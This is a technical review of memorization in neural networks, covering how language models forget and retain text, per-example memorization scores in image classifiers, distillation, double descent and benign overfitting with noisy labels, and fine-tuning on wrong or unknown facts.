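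Tirumala and colleagues tested forgetting by training a model once on a held-out set of text, then returning to the normal training data. The share of held-out tokens the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first, then leveled off. Larger models leveled off at higher values, which the researchers interpret as less forgetting. But they report no comparison with models that never trained on the held-out text. Larger models would predict more of it correctly even without training on it, so the higher values may partly reflect a better general ability to predict text.

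The Hubble models give clearer evidence that forgetting matters, because some of the test texts were never inserted into the training data and serve as a comparison. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no memorization of them. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the same number of copies led to weaker memorization after training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The number of exposures a model needs to memorize a text therefore depends on their timing and spacing.

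Memorization also depends on the model's stage of training. According to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), language models memorize text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. The paper suggests that very early in training, models may not have learned enough about language to encode a passage.

Huang and colleagues studied why a larger model might retain more, using a mixture of common and rare tasks and starting with a simple linear network. A network with N units eventually keeps the N most useful features. A feature's usefulness is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature lowers that task's loss. Suppose the common tasks have features with usefulness 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, and a rare task has one with 0.03. A network with four units keeps only the first four common features.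 It may briefly learn the rare feature when an example appears, but training on the common tasks soon overwrites it. A network with five units also keeps the rare feature, because it is more useful than the fifth common one.

They then looked for the same effect in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Every 100 batches, they inserted 100 examples of an artificial task that involved comparing two tokens. Larger models kept more of what they had learned from one insertion to the next. In the neurons most important to the task, the researchers compared gradients from ordinary text with the direction that would improve performance on the task. The cosine similarity, which is zero for unrelated directions, was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a 20-million-parameter model and close to zero (± 0.02) in a 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore interfered much less with what the larger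 model had learned about the task.

Huang and colleagues argue that retaining examples for longer helps a model find the rule behind them, whereas Sobotka and colleagues suggest that memorizing examples quickly reduces the need to find it. Both could be right. The invented facts appeared in every batch, so even a small model had little time to forget them, while only models that retained something between exposures could learn the rare tasks.

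Eichin and colleagues examined forgetting in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They split the change in a passage's loss at each training step into contributions from the passage itself, from the other training text and from weight decay. Each contribution is

−(sensitivity of the passage's loss) × (size of the update) × (cosine of the angle between them)

A positive cosine means the update lowers the loss and strengthens the memory, while a negative one means it causes forgetting. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared five times or fewer.

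For most of training, updates from other text kept making the 1-billion-parameter model forget frequently repeated passages, and it needed more copies to relearn them. These updates had little average effect on the rarer memorized passages, which helps explain how the model could retain them after so few exposures. Other text and weight decay caused less forgetting in larger models, and in the largest, weight decay slightly helped memorization.

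Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less, but say their results contradict the finding that larger models memorize faster. Their results are weak evidence against that finding. They sampled memorized passages separately for each model, so they did not compare how quickly models of different sizes memorize the same text. A larger model memorizes more passages, perhaps including harder ones that a smaller model never learns, and these could make it look slower. The Hubble and Pythia experiments with inserted text avoid this problem, and both suggest that larger models memorize faster.

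Tirumala and colleagues trained without weight decay, so it can't explain the slower forgetting they reported. Weaker interference from other text could explain it, and is consistent with the gradients that Huang and colleagues measured. That interference was mostly accidental, as when text about cooking disturbs a memory about chess. But other text can also directly contradict a false statement about a familiar subject. For example, every document that mentions Paris as the capital of France pushes the model away from the false answer "Lyon". A larger model may have more room to keep unrelated memories apart, but that would not remove this conflict.

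## Which training examples larger classifiers memorize more, and which less

Most studies of language models report one level of memorization for a whole training set. Image classifiers require little enough compute that researchers can retrain them hundreds of times, measure memorization for each example, and see which ones a larger network memorizes more. They use Feldman's memorization score, which is an example's in-sample accuracy (how often networks trained with it output its given label) minus its out-of-sample accuracy (how often networks trained without it output that label).

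### Estimating the score

The direct method removes one example, retrains the network many times, and repeats this for every other example. Feldman and Zhang calculate that this would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples, even if each score could be off by about 0.1. Their shortcut trains each network on its own random 70% of the data. Each example is then missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so they can score every example with the same set of networks. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

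Lukasik and colleagues wanted scores for many network sizes, so they trained only 400 networks per size. About 280 of these had trained on any given image and 120 had not. If half of the 120 output the image's label, the standard error of the image's score is about 0.05. Averages over a whole dataset are much more precise.

### Why memorizing rare examples can help

Feldman proposed the score as part of an argument that accurate classifiers sometimes have to memorize. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as tabbies and hairless cats. Many are rare, so a training set of n examples contains some subpopulations only once. In a simplified model with correct labels, he proved that

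error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the network gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, E is an average over subpopulations, and τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, meaning the only example from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. A classifier that guesses the labels of one-offs among ten classes gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15%.

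Some one-offs come from subpopulations so rare that memorizing them is useless, but a learner can't tell which. The same is true of a one-off with a wrong label, as long as the given label is the learner's best guess. This argument doesn't apply to a mislabeled example of a common kind, where memorizing the label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing high-scoring examples. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the loss came from the paired test images. In the pairs with the strongest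 influence, however, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photos.

Becker and colleagues found that the effect of penalizing memorization depends on how thinly the data cover each class. They gave each image a random label, added an output layer to predict it, and penalized the network whenever that layer succeeded. The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it on the much smaller CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet with few images in some classes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

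### The average score rises, then falls

Lukasik and colleagues trained ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100. The average score rose with depth up to 20 layers, then fell slightly. Accuracies on the training and test sets show how this can happen:

| Layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| 14 | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
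| 20 | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| 32 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| 44 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| 56 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| 110 | 100% | 73% | 27 points |

Feldman showed that the average memorization score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. When networks are too small to fit the whole training set, extra layers raise training accuracy faster than test accuracy, so the gap widens. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, any gain in test accuracy narrows the gap. Going from 56 to 110 layers, for example, raises test accuracy by 2 points and narrows the gap by the same amount.

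The gap in the table peaks at 32 to 56 layers, while the measured score peaks in shallower networks. This is probably because the networks used for scoring trained on only 70% of the images, and smaller training sets are easier to fit.

On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues compared five sizes of MobileNet, a family of compact classifiers. None came close to fitting the whole training set, and the average memorization score rose with each increase in size. So whether larger networks memorize more on average depends on whether they have already fitted the data.

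A toy experiment suggests why larger networks predict unseen examples better. Lukasik and colleagues arranged one class of points in a ring and put the other class outside it, along with a few outliers in the middle. They left one outlier out of training. A network with four hidden layers learned a single region that covered both the remaining outliers and the missing one. A network with one hidden layer learned separate regions and often got the missing point wrong. The larger network had a lower memorization score for that outlier because it could classify the point correctly without training on it.

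Becker and colleagues object that the score measures generalization. If a dataset contains two nearly identical images unlike anything else in their class, training on either one lets the network predict the other, so both get low scores even if the network memorizes them. The objection is sound, and it means that the average score falls in larger networks because they generalize better. The fall doesn't show that they store less, and by Becker and colleagues' own measure, wider networks store more.

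### Four kinds of trajectory

The average score fell only slightly as ResNets grew, but individual scores changed more in both directions, with more images near 0 and more near 1. Widening a 32-layer ResNet had the same effect as adding layers.

Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 training images by how their scores changed with depth. They ignored changes smaller than a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff matters:

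| Change in score as depth increases | Cutoff of 0.05 | Cutoff of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

A score that rises steeply and then drops by 0.07 counts as "rising, then falling" in the first column and as "increasing" in the second. The lower cutoff is about equal to the standard error for a hard image, so some of the changes that exceed it are probably noise.

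Scores decrease, or rise and eventually fall, for 46% of the images with the lower cutoff and 29% with the higher one. With the higher cutoff, slightly more images have increasing scores. These counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models memorize "most" examples less.

Images with constant scores were mostly easy ones that no network needed to memorize. Images whose scores decreased, or rose and then fell, tended to be hard but correctly labeled. Ambiguous and mislabeled images were prominent among those with increasing scores. An increasing score alone is weak evidence of a wrong label, though, because the 8-layer network failed to fit a third of the training set, so many correctly labeled images must have gained in score because deeper networks could fit them.

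### Why scores rise for wrong labels

To exclude that effect, Lukasik and colleagues also looked at images that the 20-layer network already fitted. For these, in-sample accuracy is close to 1, so the score is about 1 minus the out-of-sample accuracy. The scores below are calculated that way from four of their examples:

| Label in the dataset | Unseen, 20 layers | Unseen, 110 layers | Score, 20 layers | Score, 110 layers | Most common answer, 110 layers |
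|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.14 | Plain |
| Bowl | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.13 | Bowl |
| Willow tree | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | Forest |
| Telephone | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | Television |

The larger network correctly classifies the images of the plain and the bowl without having trained on them, so it has less to memorize. It classifies the willow tree image as a forest, which is reasonable but differs from the dataset's label. It therefore has to memorize the label "willow tree", which the smaller network often predicted without having trained on the image.

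The same happens with a clear labeling error. Without training on one image labeled "sunflower", the 20-layer networks classified it as "willow tree", "forest" or "maple tree" 78% of the time, and the 110-layer networks did so 99% of the time. They could therefore have answered "sunflower" at most 22% and 1% of the time, respectively. Better networks are less likely to predict the incorrect label without training on it, so they must memorize it to fit it.

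Larger classifiers may memorize an ambiguous image more or less than smaller ones do, depending on which plausible label the dataset uses. Classifiers sometimes predicted "bee" for two images labeled "sunflower". Out-of-sample accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.75 on one and fell from 0.76 to 0.48 on the other.

This mechanism can barely raise the scores of random errors. The 20-layer network gets 33% of test images wrong. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes, it would guess any particular wrong label about 0.3% of the time, leaving a better network almost no room to lower that rate. Scores for random errors therefore rise with size only while larger networks still fit more of the errors. Scores for systematic errors can even fall if better networks learn the pattern.

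A larger network can memorize less on average and still memorize more of the wrong labels. In an invented example, 10% of labels are wrong, and their average memorization score rises from 0.70 to 0.98 as the network grows, while the average for correct labels falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The overall average then falls from 0.295 to 0.278. Lukasik and colleagues identified mislabeled images by inspection rather than inserting known errors, so their results show the direction of the change for wrong labels but not its size.

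### Larger language models

Language models usually train on each text only a few times and reproduce little of it exactly. This makes them more like the ImageNet networks, which had not fitted their data, than the deep ResNets on CIFAR-100, so their memorization scores should still be rising with size. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) supports this. It estimates how much training on a text improves a Pythia model's predictions of that text, and finds stronger and longer-lasting memorization in larger models.

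Other studies count all the passages a model can reproduce word for word, including those it could have predicted anyway. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), the number of memorized passages grew as models went from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Rare passages that didn't follow a predictable template, the closest equivalent to arbitrary labels, rose from 4.49% to 11.34% of the total.

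Larger models memorize most of what smaller ones do, and more. According to *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, a 14-billion-parameter model memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that a 0.5-billion-parameter model had memorized from the same data, plus many others.

*TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison in which a 1-billion-parameter model memorized less than a 70-million-parameter one, but the larger model had trained at a tenth of the smaller one's learning rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Lukasik and colleagues used the same training settings for every ResNet on CIFAR-100, so a difference in learning rate can't explain their results.

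### Distillation and the examples it affects

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns from the output probabilities of a trained network (the teacher), which is usually larger. Lukasik and colleagues found that this reduces memorization, mainly on the examples that larger networks memorize more. With a 110-layer teacher, a 32-layer student's training accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, while its test accuracy rose from 69% to 73%. Of the images whose memorization scores distillation reduced, 97% were images whose scores increase with depth, although such images make up only 17.5% of the training set. A 32-layer teacher also reduced memorization in a 32-layer student, so the teacher doesn't have to be larger.

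Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. A Pythia student with 1.4 billion parameters reproduced 0.07% of its training examples, while a normally trained model of the same size reproduced 0.17%. The 12-billion-parameter teacher had memorized 1,955 examples that the normally trained model had not, and the student memorized only 18 of them.

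Students can also memorize more when they learn from a teacher's written outputs. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students only on their teachers' translations. The students still exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the original reference translations than same-size models trained on those references. Among the translations reproduced, the share that could be completed from only part of the source sentence was 57% higher for the students than for the same-size models.

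The pattern was different for poorly matched training pairs, which were the closest equivalent to wrong labels in this experiment. When the models translated the source sentences from these pairs, the students did best and the large teachers did worst, even compared with small models trained on the same flawed references. Dankers and Raunak attribute part of this to the teachers' greater capacity. Longer training may also have contributed, since the teachers trained for 300,000 steps and the students for 100,000.

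## How memorized wrong labels affect predictions on new inputs as networks grow

A network that reproduces every wrong label in its training set can still be accurate on new inputs. Memorized errors reduce accuracy more when they affect predictions farther from the mislabeled examples, and this distance changes as networks grow.

### One wrong label on a line

Suppose each input is a number from 0 to 10, and the true label is always +1. The training set contains the eleven whole numbers, all labeled correctly except 5, which is labeled −1. A model predicts +1 when its output is positive and −1 when it is negative. Many models can fit all eleven labels, but their predictions differ greatly on the inputs in between.

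A nearest-neighbor classifier copies the label of the closest training example. It is wrong from 4.5 to 5.5, which is 10% of the range.

A polynomial of degree 10 has eleven coefficients, so exactly one such polynomial fits the eleven labels:

p(x) = 1 − 2·L(x)

Here L(x) is the product of (x − j)/(5 − j) over every whole number j from 0 to 10 except 5. It equals 1 at the mislabeled example and 0 at the other ten, but it swings widely between them. At x = 0.5, L is about 4.9 and the output is about −8.9, even though the examples on both sides are labeled +1. The polynomial is wrong on about 31% of the range, and more than half of that portion lies near the two ends, far from the wrong label.

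A network with three ReLU units can cut a narrow notch instead:

f(x) = 1 − (2/h)·[max(x − 5 + h, 0) − 2·max(x − 5, 0) + max(x − 5 − h, 0)]

The output is −1 at 5 and returns to 1 at a distance h on either side. With h = 0.1, the network is wrong only from 4.95 to 5.05, which is 1% of the range. A network with spare units can fit a dip this narrow, though gradient descent may produce a wider one.

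*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that large networks trained on images output the wrong labels over large volumes of input space around the mislabeled training images. Because images have thousands of dimensions, even a large volume around a mislabeled cat photo may contain hardly any other real photos.

A new photo is also likely to resemble many correctly labeled ones. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) compared training examples by their internal representations in small networks. For roughly 70% of the mislabeled examples, most of the nearest neighbors belonged to the example's true class. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reported that this share became unstable with 40% label noise because correctly labeled neighbors were sparser.

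### A peak in error where networks can barely fit the data

Networks that can only just fit their training labels behave like the polynomial. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10, with random errors in 0% to 20% of the labels. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs without weight decay.

With label noise, test error fell as the networks widened, then rose to a peak, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak came at the interpolation threshold, the size at which networks first fit nearly all the training labels. Without added noise, the CIFAR-10 curve only flattened there, but the CIFAR-100 curve still peaked. Adding label noise or training examples moved the peak toward larger networks, because the networks had more to fit.

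Networks at the peak in test error and much larger networks both fit nearly all their wrong labels, yet the larger ones make fewer mistakes on new pictures. The share of wrong labels a network memorizes therefore doesn't by itself determine how much they harm its predictions.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold, effectively only one network fits the data, and forcing it to fit wrong labels ruins its predictions on new inputs. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one that still predicts well. Theorists have proved this for linear models, but Nakkiran and colleagues offer it only as an intuition for deep networks.

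Longer training also lets a network fit more examples, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again within one training run. With 10% label noise, the test error sometimes ended lower than its first minimum. The drop in held-out accuracy that Arpit and colleagues saw as networks fitted wrong labels may therefore be temporary in a large enough network. A network that can barely fit the data doesn't recover this way, so it does best if training stops early.

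Because of the peak, more training data can also make a model worse. Translation models of some sizes had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than when trained on 4,000, because the larger dataset moved the threshold closer to those sizes.

Statisticians describe the peak in terms of bias and variance. Across many networks trained on different samples of data, bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is how much the individual predictions scatter around that average. With squared loss, the expected error is bias² plus variance. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that bias falls steadily with width, while variance rises and then falls. Label noise increases the variance, and when the variance is large enough, the total error peaks too.

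If variance causes the peak, averaging the predictions of many networks should remove it. Cheng and Spiegel tested this in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), using five-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary networks with the averaged predictions of eight networks trained by gradient descent with added noise, which keeps sampling different plausible solutions. With 20% of the labels randomized, only the ordinary networks showed a clear peak.

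They also randomized every label. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 10% for each class, which gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. At a width near the peak, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the observed label a probability of about 1 in 5,800, while the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303. The ordinary networks were confidently wrong because they carried memorized noise over to new pictures.

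This comparison changes both the training method and the averaging, so Cheng and Spiegel also averaged the predictions of ordinary networks. With 20% noise, widening the networks from 8 to 10 no longer raised the error once they averaged at least 32 networks. With fully random labels, some of the rise in loss remained after they averaged 16. Many of the mistakes at the peak therefore differ from one network to the next, though the evidence is weaker for fully random labels.

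Double descent also appears in modular arithmetic, where Liu and Lu found it with all three optimizers they used. With some unit types, however, accuracy on new sums stopped improving beyond a certain width. As described earlier, even networks that answered new sums poorly contained the correct rule. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites similar evidence that simple classifiers trained on the internal layers of other deep networks can generalize better than the networks' own outputs.

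### Under heavy noise, error rises again

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise, test loss eventually rises again as networks widen, so a network of intermediate width does best. They call this rise the final ascent. It is an exception to double descent, which suggests that a large enough network always avoids the harm from memorizing wrong labels.

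The experiments varied the width of two-layer networks trained on MNIST, and of 34-layer ResNets and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some label errors were random, while others depended on the true class, with trucks labeled as automobiles and deer as horses.

The noise level needed for a final ascent, where the loss rises again at large widths, depended on weight decay, the type of label error and the amount of training data. On one-fifth of CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors, networks showed ordinary double descent with a weight decay of 0.0005 but a final ascent with 0.001. On all of CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, 40% random errors produced no final ascent, while 30% class-dependent errors did. On MNIST with 60% random errors, the ascent appeared when networks trained on a twentieth of the data but not when they trained on half of it.

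Xue and colleagues explain the ascent by splitting the variance into two parts. One would exist even with clean labels, and rises and then falls as width increases. The other comes from label noise and can keep rising. They derive both for a linear network with a random, fixed first layer, trained on numerical labels that contain random noise. A penalty on large weights, similar to weight decay, limits how closely the second layer fits the labels.

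When training examples are very plentiful, their result has a simple form. The inputs can vary in many directions, and the network learns a share f of the true signal in each one. It also takes in the same share of the noise, so the error in that direction is

(1 − f)² + κ·f²

Here κ is the variance of the noise divided by the number of examples per input dimension. As the network widens, f approaches 1:

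| Share learned (f) | Error with κ = 0 | Error with κ = 0.1 | Error with κ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Without noise, more width always reduces the error. With κ = 0.64, the error is lowest when f is about 0.61, and beyond that the network gains more noise than signal. Doubling the number of examples halves κ, which explains why the rise in error is weaker with more data.

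The formula also helps explain why, surprisingly, stronger regularization makes the final ascent look steeper. A stronger penalty makes f grow more slowly with width, so the best width is larger. At that width, f is more nearly equal across directions, and the error is lower. The ascent then looks steeper mainly because intermediate networks have improved. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern with the loss term that Liu and colleagues designed to prevent memorization. With that term, a final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with only 40% random label errors.

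The formula covers the case where examples vastly outnumber units, so the network can't memorize every label. Xue and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with similar numbers of examples and input dimensions. The ascent appeared in many of them, but not when the examples were few and the penalty was weak. Because the formula doesn't describe networks that fit every label exactly, it is best read as explaining how noise can outweigh signal in a wider model.

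Reducing the number of trainable weights can also lower test loss. Xue and colleagues fixed a random share of a network's weights at zero and trained the rest on photos of cars with labeling errors from web searches. Whether about 29% or 71% of the labels were wrong, test loss was lowest when only some of the weights could train. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, wide networks with most of their weights fixed at zero had the lowest losses.

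### Benign overfitting

Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits all its training labels, including noisy ones, and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) uses a looser, more easily tested definition, under which validation performance must not drop as the model fits more of the training set.

By that standard, an 18-layer ResNet overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10, because it fitted the whole training set in 200 epochs without harming its validation performance. When Wen and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, its validation loss rose as it fitted more of the training set, so its overfitting was not benign.

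They attribute the difference to label noise combined with too few parameters per example. ImageNet contains many mislabeled pictures, and the network had only about 10 parameters per training example. The two runs also differ in dataset, network and training schedule, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

Wen and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about linear classifiers trained on two clusters of points. Let ρ be the share of flipped labels and r the number of parameters per example. If r stays fixed as the dataset grows, a classifier that fits every noisy label has

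error ≥ min{0.023, (ρ/(c·r))·e^(−c·r/ρ)}

where c is a constant. More data alone can't push the error below this bound. With clean labels, or if training on noisy labels stops early, the error shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

The bound falls as r grows, but a lower bound can fall without the error falling. Wen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that wrong labels harm larger models less. When they flipped 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the 18-layer ResNet's validation accuracy rose and then fell during training, and the fall was sharper with more noise. They then fixed the noise at 20% and widened a 16-layer ResNet up to fourfold. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the final accuracy increased with width, with the largest gains among the narrower networks. The extra width reduced the damage from memorizing wrong labels, but stopping training early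 avoided much of it at any width.

These results are compatible with the final ascent, as a comparison of the CIFAR-10 experiments shows:

| Experiment | Share of CIFAR-10 used | Label noise | Weight decay | At the largest widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | All | Up to 20%, random | None | Test error falls |
| Wen and colleagues | All | 20%, random | 0.0005 | Final accuracy rises |
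| Xue and colleagues | One-fifth | 20%, random | 0.0005 | Test loss falls |
| Xue and colleagues | One-fifth | 20%, random | 0.001 | Test loss rises |
| Xue and colleagues | All | 40%, random | 0.0005 | No final ascent |
| Xue and colleagues | All | 30%, class-dependent | 0.0005 | Test loss rises |

Larger networks did better on new inputs than smaller ones when label noise was random and moderate, data was plentiful and there was little regularization. Spare capacity helps less when label errors depend on the class, because these errors are partly systematic and can carry over to new inputs.

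Some proofs also cover networks with hidden layers. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found a sharp boundary between benign and harmful overfitting. As Xue and colleagues describe it, overfitting is benign when the number of examples multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio is large enough. But according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all such results for neural networks require many more input dimensions than examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet that condition, because it has 3,072 numbers per picture and 50,000 training pictures.

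### Rules and facts

A language model has to memorize arbitrary facts as well as learn rules, though the work on benign overfitting treats memorization as a side effect. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a task that requires both memorizing facts and learning a rule.

Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", chosen as +1 or −1 by a coin flip. The model doesn't know which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues measure two errors:

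- The memorization error is the share of facts in the training set for which the model outputs the other label.
- The generalization error is the share of new inputs for which the model's answer differs from the rule.

Half the facts agree with the rule by chance, so a model that follows the rule perfectly and stores nothing has a memorization error of 50%.

A linear classifier can't both fit the facts and learn the rule well when there are about twice as many examples as dimensions. It has only one weight per dimension, and using those weights to fit the facts pulls them away from the rule. Farné and colleagues therefore studied networks with a wide, random first layer, in which only the output weights are trained. Wider networks achieved better combinations of error on the facts and error on the rule, and quickly approached the performance of an infinitely wide network.

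In the infinite case, a prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Two different random inputs with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so their similarity is small. Leaving out a constant, it is approximately

two different inputs: μ₁² × (dot product / d)

an input and itself: μ₁² + μ⋆²

The μ₁² part can represent the rule, which is linear. The μ⋆² part appears only when the network is given a training input again, so it can store that input's label without affecting other predictions, as the notch does in the one-dimensional example.

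The μ⋆² part also affects how well the network learns the rule. When training minimizes squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights, predictions on new inputs depend on the sum λ + μ⋆². The generalization error is lowest when

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

Memorizing every fact requires λ to be close to zero. One predictor can therefore memorize every fact and also reach the lowest generalization error available to these networks when μ⋆²/μ₁² equals the expression in parentheses. That value is about 0.94 with 10% facts, 1.45 with 20%, and 5.3 with 50%, so a larger share of arbitrary labels requires relatively more storage.

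If the ratio is too low, the network needs a positive penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, but the penalty prevents it from memorizing some of the facts. ReLU units have a ratio of about 0.36, which is too low when facts make up 10% of the data. If the ratio is too high, the network memorizes every fact but learns the rule less well, and no positive penalty can correct this.

At the right ratio, memorization adds very little error on new inputs. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, a network that stores every fact gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method, which needn't store any facts. The gap widens with more data because the network needs about four times as many examples to halve its error, while the best method needs only twice as many. The network has this disadvantage at every penalty strength, so dropping the requirement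 to memorize doesn't remove it.

Farné and colleagues then tested networks that learn their own features. The rule was to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photos, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 photos of automobiles. After training each network, they froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with different penalties. With random features, the network with the best accuracy on new cats and dogs no longer reproduced many of the automobile labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the most accurate version still gave every automobile its assigned label.

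Learned features can therefore remove a trade-off that fixed features impose. But automobiles look very different from cats and dogs, so storing their labels doesn't conflict with the rule. Mislabeled cats would be a harder test, because the network would have to keep each exception from affecting its predictions for similar, correctly labeled cats.

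## Wrong answers in the fine-tuning of pretrained language models

Most of the networks in the experiments on wrong labels started from random parameters. People usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a huge collection of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples of that task. The model often favors the right answer before fine-tuning begins, so training it to give a wrong one has to override what it learned earlier.

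### How existing knowledge changes the first steps

Suppose a pretrained model classifies reviews as positive or negative, and gives the true sentiment a probability of 0.98 each time. Someone fine-tunes it on 100 similar reviews, 10 of which have flipped labels. As in the linear classifier described earlier, each label's push on the weights is proportional to 1 minus its probability. The 90 correct labels contribute a total push of 1.8, and the 10 wrong ones contribute 9.8. The wrong labels therefore dominate from the first step, unlike in training from scratch, where the correct labels dominate at first.

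The model still doesn't output the wrong labels right away. The reviews have a lot in common, so the early steps mostly make the model less sure about all of them. The pushes balance when its probability for the true sentiment falls to 0.9, where each group contributes 9. The model still gives the true answer for every review at that point, and it has to learn something specific to a review to output its flipped label. If 40 of the labels were flipped, the pushes would balance at 0.6, much closer to 0.5, where the model's answers change.

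Questions of fact have less in common with one another, so the gap between the model's most probable answer and the given label matters more. A language model gives each possible answer a score, and the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.98 and "Lyon" has 0.001, the scores differ by ln(980) ≈ 6.9, and training has to close that gap before the model answers "Lyon". For a village the model has learned little about, the most probable answer might have a probability of 0.05 and the given label 0.01, a gap of ln(5) ≈ 1.6. Both labels start with a large loss (6.9 and 4.6), but the gap for the second is less than a quarter as large.

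Mistaken rewards in reinforcement learning face a further obstacle. In that kind of training, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In the simplest version, the average push on an answer's score is

p × (reward for this answer − average reward)

where p is the answer's probability. If a faulty grader rewards only "Lyon", the push toward "Lyon" starts at about 0.001, compared with 0.999 for a wrong label in ordinary fine-tuning. The model has to produce the wrong answer by chance before a reward can reinforce it. Practical methods rescale rewards, which changes these numbers, and a wrong answer that the model already gives often has no such handicap.

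### Facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how prior knowledge affects how fast a model fits its training examples. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from a public database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

The researchers first tested which facts the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different sample questions and answers, and collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers to each prompt. They called a fact "unknown" if none of these answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

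The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had fitted most of the known facts but only a small share of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had fitted all of them. The known facts were faster to fit partly because the model already knew the answers and only had to learn the expected format.

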